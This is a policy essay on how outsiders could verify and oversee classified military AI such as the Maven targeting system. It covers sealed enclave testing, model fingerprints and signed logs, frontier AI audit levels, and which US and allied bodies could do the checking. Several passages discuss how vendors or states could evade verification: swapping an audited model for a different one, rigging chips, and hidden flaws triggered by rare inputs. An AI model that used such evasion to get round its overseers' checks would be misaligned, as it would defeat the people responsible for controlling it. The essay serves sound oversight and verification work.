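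In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check that a nuclear warhead is real without measuring its secret design. Inspectors fire neutrons through the object at detectors that count them. Beforehand, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count, chosen so that a real warhead will bring every detector to the same total. Suppose a real warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one detector and 450 reach another. The host starts them at 700 and 550, and both end at about 1,000. The inspectors see the same number everywhere and learn nothing about the warhead's shape. If a fake lets 500 neutrons reach the first detector, that detector ends at 1,200, and the inspectors know the object is fake.

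A dishonest host could choose the detectors' starting counts so that a fake warhead would pass. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors randomly choose which set to use on the object being inspected and which to use on a warhead they already trust. A cheating host has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection in one round, but only about a 3 percent chance over five rounds.

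The inspectors still need a warhead they can trust. They could choose one at random from missiles on active duty, since a country is unlikely to put fakes on those. AI inspectors could similarly take a model's fingerprint from a computer in a working unit instead of from a copy that the vendor supplies.

Researchers at Princeton tested the neutron method on metal cubes in 2016. No treaty has yet used either this method or an information barrier to confirm that warheads are genuine before they are dismantled. Much of the delay is political, but it still suggests that rival countries may not trust a new device as soon as it works in a laboratory.

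### How close these methods are to use

Whether sealed testing is ready to use depends on who might cheat. A vendor and a government agency that both want the test to succeed could probably copy Google's pilot now, at least for a model that fits on one chip. The pilot's enclave slowed the computation by less than 5 percent, and most of the effort went into legal work and code review. Larger models need many chips working together, which Trask and colleagues describe as the next step. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

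A company that sets out to deceive its auditors is harder to guard against. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They place the best current practice at level 1 and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors can rule out serious deception only at level 4, and they judge that neither level 3 nor 4 is feasible yet.

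Rival governments are the hardest case, because they have the resources to attack the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected basic enclave tests to be available soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by such a state. They thought that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, but that engineers could probably design and test a version of one, a separate security processor, in under two years and then add it to existing AI chips. They also noted that physical inspection can often substitute for missing technology.

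Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Countries will probably be able to evade the technical methods, such as chip security features and devices that monitor traffic between chips, until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews need much less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work.

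Rivals might also refuse to trust each other's chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that each side could supply its own security processor, with the device locking if the two disagree. Inspectors could also take apart one chip in every 1,000. If a cheat had slipped 1,000 rigged chips into production, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. But a forger might need only one rigged chip to fake a test record, and the inspectors would then have a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. For a sealed test, inspectors should therefore choose the chip themselves, at random, from a large stock.

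### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid record shows that the model with one fingerprint earned a certain score on the test with another. It leaves several questions open:

| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the tested model the one in use? | Signed logs and surprise inspections |
| Had the vendor seen the test? | Records of who handled it, and interviews with them |
| Were the labels right? | Independent checks of a random sample, with people judging the doubtful cases |
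| Did the test resemble war? | The judgment of experienced users and intelligence analysts |
| Is 87 percent good enough? | The judgment of the commanders who will rely on the system |

Technology can help most with checking whether the model in use is the one that was tested. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a vendor may want to test one version and give customers another, because the version that scores best in an audit may not be the most useful commercially. Each computer could sign a log of the fingerprints of the models it runs. Commercial services already do something similar. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that publishes which versions of the model, supporting software and standing instructions it has approved. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that puts signed test results in a public registry,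 where users can check that they are using the audited model.

For Maven, the fingerprint would have to cover the confidence threshold and the language model's instructions as well as the weights. Some computers at the front may lack a suitable chip or a reliable connection, so inspectors would have to visit a random sample of those computers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. A changed fingerprint in the logs could trigger the lapse.

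Wrong labels can make a correctly calculated score misleading. Suppose analysts marked each of the 1,000 images as "launcher" or "no launcher" and got 30 wrong. If the detector scored 87 percent against those labels, its true score could be anywhere from 84 to 90 percent, depending on how many of the analysts' mistakes it shared. Independent analysts could estimate the number of wrong labels by rechecking a random sample against better evidence. A log can show who labeled an image and when, but someone still has to decide what a blurred shape is.

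No log can show whether a test resembled war or whether a score is high enough. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that even if treaty inspectors can prove that a model meets a technical limit, someone has to judge whether the limit deals with the danger. A score also can't rule out a hidden flaw that only a rare input triggers, because the test may not include that input.

A sealed test of one model also leaves out the rest of the system. Even if Maven's vision models had scored perfectly, the record of the school in Minab would still have been out of date.

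## Choosing an institution that outsiders could trust

Someone has to write the questions for a sealed test, check the labels and decide whether a score of 87 percent is good enough. People without a clearance can't watch any of this, so how much they trust the score will depend on who did the work.

An institution that checks secret AI on the public's behalf needs seven things:

1. Access it can enforce. It can demand the model, the logs and the test cases, and it can do something about a refusal, such as going to court.
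2. Technical skill. Its own staff can run and score a model, so they don't have to accept the vendor's analysis.
3. Protected funding and tenure. The officials it criticises can't cut its budget or fire its leaders.
4. Freedom to publish. It writes its own public summary, and can tell readers when someone made it cut a passage.
5. Security. It can hold a list of a system's errors without losing it to a spy or a reporter.
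6. Speed. It can finish before the military replaces the model.
7. Consequences. A bad verdict delays, limits or ends the use of the system.

The table roughly rates how well six candidates could check a classified Pentagon system. It assumes that Congress restores the testing office, gives GAO access to intelligence work and fills all five seats on the privacy board. It rates the other three candidates as they are now.

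| Candidate | Access | Skill | Protection | Publishing | Security | Speed | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored testing office | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Technical unit at GAO | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Privacy board | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Panels of cleared outsiders | Poor | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |
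| Government AI institutes | Poor | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Private auditors | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor |

No American candidate is both well protected from firing and able to act on its findings, partly for constitutional reasons. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can fire the heads of most executive bodies. GAO's head works for Congress and is much harder to fire. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. GAO can therefore tell the Pentagon that a targeting system doesn't work, but Congress probably couldn't give it the power to switch the system off.

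### The testing office and GAO

The testing office already has the legal right to see the Pentagon's test records, and major weapons can't enter full production until it has reported. Restoring the office would mean rebuilding its staff and publishing its annual reports again. Congress could also set a minimum staff size by law, as Patel recommends for other oversight offices.

The office would still be part of the defense secretary's department. Carroll Quade signed DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) while performing the director's duties without holding the post. The law requires the president to explain to Congress why he removed a director, but that protection probably doesn't extend to a stand-in.

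For AI, Congress would also need a substitute for the rule about full production. It could cap the number of users until the office has reported. Under a cap of 1,000, for example, one corps could have tried the Maven Smart System in realistic conditions before tens of thousands of people depended on it.

GAO's head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early. GAO could build a unit for testing AI around the engineers and data scientists on its science and technology team. Congress would have to give the unit a clear right to examine "core" intelligence work and to sue for the records, which GAO can't do now.

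A unit of 30 people, at $300,000 each, would cost about $9 million a year. If it audited 12 systems a year, it would take more than 31 years to cover the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February 2026. It would do better to audit every system that helps choose targets and a random sample of the rest.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviewed the NSA's phone-records program, is the nearest American model for a standing body. It has five members, no more than three from one party, and they can read classified records. Patel notes that the board has also reviewed the Transportation Security Administration's use of AI-based facial recognition. But its mandate is counterterrorism, which would exclude most of Maven's work in the war with Iran. Patel thinks the board's mission and resources would have to grow significantly before it could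 check national security AI in general.

In January 2025 President Trump fired the board's three Democrats. One seat was already empty, so this left only Beth Williams, a Republican, on a board that needs three members for a quorum. Two of the Democrats sued, and that May a federal judge ruled their firings void, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). In July the D.C. Circuit (2025) sided with the administration while the appeal continued. The two had argued that the board couldn't do its legal duty without a quorum, but the court noted that similar arguments had failed at the Supreme Court.

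The appeal was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to side with the fired members. Their chances look poor because the board's statute doesn't expressly limit the president's power to remove members, and in October the Supreme Court declined to hear a fired National Labor Relations Board member's case, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*.

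Williams told a conference in February 2025 that the board was "open for business", as Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* reports. In April 2026 its staff published a report on Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes the report as largely favorable. The report found that the program still produced significant intelligence, and warned that the FBI might miss threats because it was searching the data for information about Americans less often. An American Civil Liberties Union lawyer said that nobody should take the report seriously. The board replied that its staff were following rules that a full board had adopted in October 2024.

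The report may well be right about the program's value. It cites cases in which the data helped diplomats free American hostages, and professional staff with access to classified records are better placed to judge its value than their critics. But the board's 2014 report on phone records included two dissents, which showed readers where the majority's argument was weakest. A board with one member can't produce a dissent, and it has no members from the other party whose agreement might reassure people who distrust the administration.

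Foreign governments have noticed the loss too. Travis LeBlanc, one of the fired members, told Just Security that Europeans were worried about an agreement that lets companies send personal data to the United States. The agreement's promise to protect that data adequately relied substantially on the board's independent reports.

### Panels of cleared outsiders

JASON is a group of about 70 scholars, mostly university scientists, who have studied secret technical questions for the government since about 1960. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the group insists on choosing its own members, so a sponsor can't shape a study by picking who writes it. The members also have other careers, which makes it easier for them to give unwelcome advice.

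But JASON depends on the government to ask it a question, supply the records and pay. In April 2019 the Pentagon chose not to renew JASON's contract. Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, called this a "startling blow" to independent science advice. FAS (2019) reported that Congress then ordered the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON, and expected the acquisition office to manage it instead of the research and engineering office.

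The 2027 defense bill may reverse that move. Section 223 of the final text from the U.S. House of Representatives is titled "Modification to the advisory role of the JASON scientific advisory group". The Senate's earlier section of the same name, posted on Bill Sponsor, would put the research and engineering office back in charge of JASON. It would also have the Pentagon cover the overhead JASON needs to deliver its work, whereas current law lets it pay only part. The steadier funding would help, but the change of sponsor is a problem for anyone who wants JASON to judge Maven, because the research and engineering chief also oversees the AI office that runs Maven.

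The MITRE Corporation's contract to manage JASON day to day was also due to expire on August 27, 2026, according to a Pentagon notice in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. The department was looking for a research center that could provide "independent, objective, and conflict-free" management.

JASON's January 2017 report for the Pentagon reviewed the state of AI research and AI's possible military uses, according to FAS. Officials can learn from such a study what to worry about, but it doesn't measure whether a fielded system works. JASON's scientists could probably measure that if they had the logs, but they couldn't repeat the measurement every time the model changed.

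The National Academies, a private body that Congress chartered to advise the government, can assemble a cleared committee on almost any subject. One committee examined whether the Air Force Test Center had the skills and capacity to test AI. Academies committees can publish more freely than JASON, but their studies often take more than a year.

Officials can also close a panel before it finishes its work. The Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a major hack of telephone companies, when the administration disbanded it in early 2025, according to Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security*. A panel that Congress created by law is somewhat safer.

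### Government AI institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the AI Security Institute in Britain's science and technology department both test leading models. They have specialists that the other candidates lack, and they can test a new model in weeks. Their access depends mainly on voluntary agreements with companies. A company can leave its agreement, and none of the agreements entitle the two bodies to the military's logs.

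The institutes also test models rather than whole systems like Maven. And CAISI is the AI industry's main contact in the US government, a role that could conflict with failing the industry's products in tests. CAISI might contribute most by writing test methods and lending its specialists to a body with stronger legal powers.

### Private auditors for AI companies

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that private auditors, both businesses and nonprofits, check leading AI companies' claims about safety and security. Auditors would see secret records and publish a conclusion, as accountants do when they audit a company's books. Many of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from such a system, though being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with the whole paper.

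The proposal defines four levels of assurance:

| Level | What auditors can judge | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| 2 | More of the company as a whole, with more secret records and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | The company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet |
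| 4 | Whether the company is deceiving them about anything important | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues also address the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, to use standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could revoke accreditation, modeled on the board that Congress created to oversee accounting firms in 2002, after the Enron scandal.

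The plan explicitly covers models that companies keep for internal use, because a model can cause harm without going on sale. Level 1 would be a weak check on these models, because an auditor who relies on the company for information may never hear of a model that the company leaves off the list. At level 2, the auditor could look for such a model in the records of how the company used its computers. If the listed models accounted for only 70 percent of the computing, the auditor could ask what the other 30 percent was for.

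The timing of audits would also have to change. The proposal suggests a fresh review after major events such as a release, but an internal model has no release date. Auditors would need a different trigger, such as the first day staff use the model for real work. They would also need to keep monitoring the model, since a company can change an internal model every day without any customer noticing.

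A similar audit would fit a secret military version of a commercial model fairly well if the auditors had clearances and the contract gave them access. The paper recommends writing audits into government purchasing, with especially strong requirements for defense. It focuses mainly on safety and security, but one of its four risk categories includes harm from unreliable performance, so an auditor could reasonably ask for error rates. That would cover the vendor's part of the system, but someone else would have to check the target database and the soldiers.

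### How other countries do it

Several allies have standing bodies that review their intelligence services. They differ most in whether reviewers can search the services' computers themselves or have to ask for what they want.

| Body | Access to systems | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: CTIVD, an independent review committee | Direct | Reviewed automated tools for searching open sources |
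| Canada: NSIRA, an independent review agency | Direct at some agencies, disputed at others | Has begun a review of how security agencies use and govern AI |
| Norway: EOS Committee, elected by parliament | Direct, including during unannounced inspections | No published test of an AI system |
| UK: Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament | Asks the agencies for information | No published test of an AI system |
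| UK: Technology Advisory Panel, which advises the surveillance watchdog | Through the watchdog, whose inspectors can demand access to systems | Published a guide to judging whether a use of AI is proportionate |

Direct access to an agency's files makes it harder for the agency to steer a review. The EOS Committee's staff can look for files that nobody has mentioned to them, whereas the Senate staff who studied CIA interrogation had to rely on the CIA to hand over its files.

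A legal right of access doesn't guarantee access in practice. NSIRA is legally entitled to see almost anything except cabinet secrets, but it has complained in several annual reports about slow answers from Canada's signals intelligence agency and a lack of direct access to the agency's systems.

The British parliamentary committee has weaker access but a useful rule on publication. The prime minister can have sensitive passages removed from its reports, but the committee must state in each report whether anything was removed. An American body could easily adopt the same rule.

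These foreign bodies mostly examine legality and privacy, and none appears to have published an error rate for an AI system. NSIRA's mandate comes closest to covering whether a system works, because NSIRA may review whether an agency's use of its powers was reasonable and necessary, and it is hard to show that a program is necessary if it finds nothing. All of these bodies concentrate on intelligence and surveillance, so they might not review a weapon that an ordinary army unit uses.

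### Deeks's proposals

Ashley Deeks would mostly strengthen institutions that already exist. In her Just Security article, she suggests that Congress pass a framework law for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action law. That law requires the president to approve each operation in writing and report it to the intelligence committees. If lawmakers can't agree on a framework, she would settle for regular reports like those Congress already gets on offensive cyber operations.

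Her other proposals include a Joint Committee on AI with permanent expert staff and an interagency process for reviewing risky tools before agencies use them. In a review of her book, Patel proposes three more measures: a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, much fuller public explanations of how the military uses and tests AI, and an expert board that could be modeled on the privacy board.

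Patel supports more reporting but doubts that the covert-action model fits. Each covert operation is a separate event to report, but a system like Maven may run continuously, and no committee could read a notice about every target the system recommends. Congress could instead require a notice when the military gives a system a new task, changes its model, or finds that its error rate has passed an agreed limit. That last requirement would force the military to measure the error rate.

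Patel also asks whether members of Congress and their staff could understand what they received. A joint committee would help with that and give members one place to ask about systems that now fall under several committees. Patel expects public explanations to be either boilerplate or secret. But she points out that Congress has already required the government to review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release. Congress could require the same for verdicts on AI.

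Deeks would also rely on foreign allies, who often know what tools the United States is using and can set conditions for cooperating. NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025, so allied officers could test it and compare their results with American claims. But they too would have to keep most of their findings secret.

Most of these reforms deal with legality and accountability as much as effectiveness, and nearly all depend on someone producing a sound measurement for Congress to read.

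### Dividing the work

The candidates have different strengths, so it would probably be best to divide the work among them. The testing office would test each important system, using methods and specialists borrowed from CAISI. The GAO unit would rerun a random sample of those tests on its own cases and publish how often its results differed from the testing office's. Congress could send difficult disagreements to JASON.

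Congress could impose consequences that GAO can't, by withholding part of a program's money until GAO has reported and then voting on whether to release it. If the president fired the testing office's director and the office's tests became easier, GAO could still notice the change.

If Congress could fund only one of these reforms, the GAO unit would be the best choice for outsiders. It would be frustratingly slow, but nobody in the Pentagon would control it, so its verdicts would be worth more to outsiders than quicker ones from a body whose head has just lost his job.

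### Leaks, capture, delay and false reassurance

Military officials will worry first about leaks. More than 100,000 people use Maven, so a review team of 20 would add only 0.02 percent to the number with access. That comparison slightly understates the risk, because the reviewers would hold a list of the system's errors, which ordinary users never see. Reviewers can reduce the risk by reading the files on the military's premises and taking no copies. Secrets can also leak without outside reviewers, as when the Air Force testers' own draft memo on Gorgon Stare reached a critic in 2011.

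Capture is harder to prevent. Reviewers who spend years with an agency may come to share its outlook or hope to work there. It helps to give them fixed terms, require a waiting period before they can take a job there, and publish their dissents. Patel raises a related problem with the agencies' chief AI officers, who must both promote AI and make sure it is safe. Splitting the job would remove the conflict but might leave the person responsible for safety with little influence. An outside body might also lack influence, which is a good reason to give it legal powers that don't depend on the agency's goodwill.

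The Dutch have faced the objection about delay. A 2017 law made the services get approval from a separate board before they used certain powers, and the services complained that this slowed their work against foreign hackers. A temporary law that took effect in 2024 moved some of the checking from before an operation to during it. The CTIVD can now order the services to stop, and the services can appeal to a court. The military could similarly start using a new model with provisional approval after an automated test, and a reviewer could suspend it. This wouldn't suit every use, since a reviewer can't stop a missile that has already been launched. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest automatic monitoring for things that change quickly and occasional deep reviews for things that change slowly.

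The most serious objection is that a respected watchdog could approve a system that doesn't work, and leave people worse informed than if they had kept their doubts. To reduce this risk, a separate team could test the watchdog on 20 systems with planted faults, such as a detector that fails in snow, mixed with 20 sound ones. If it rejected 18 of the faulty systems and approved 18 of the sound ones, its approval should multiply the odds that a system works by about nine.

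With only 20 faulty systems, the estimate is rough. The watchdog might actually catch as few as 68 percent of faulty systems, in which case its approval would multiply the odds by only about three. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones. But the watchdog could publish the result without revealing anything about a real weapon, and outsiders would no longer have to guess how much its approval should raise their confidence.
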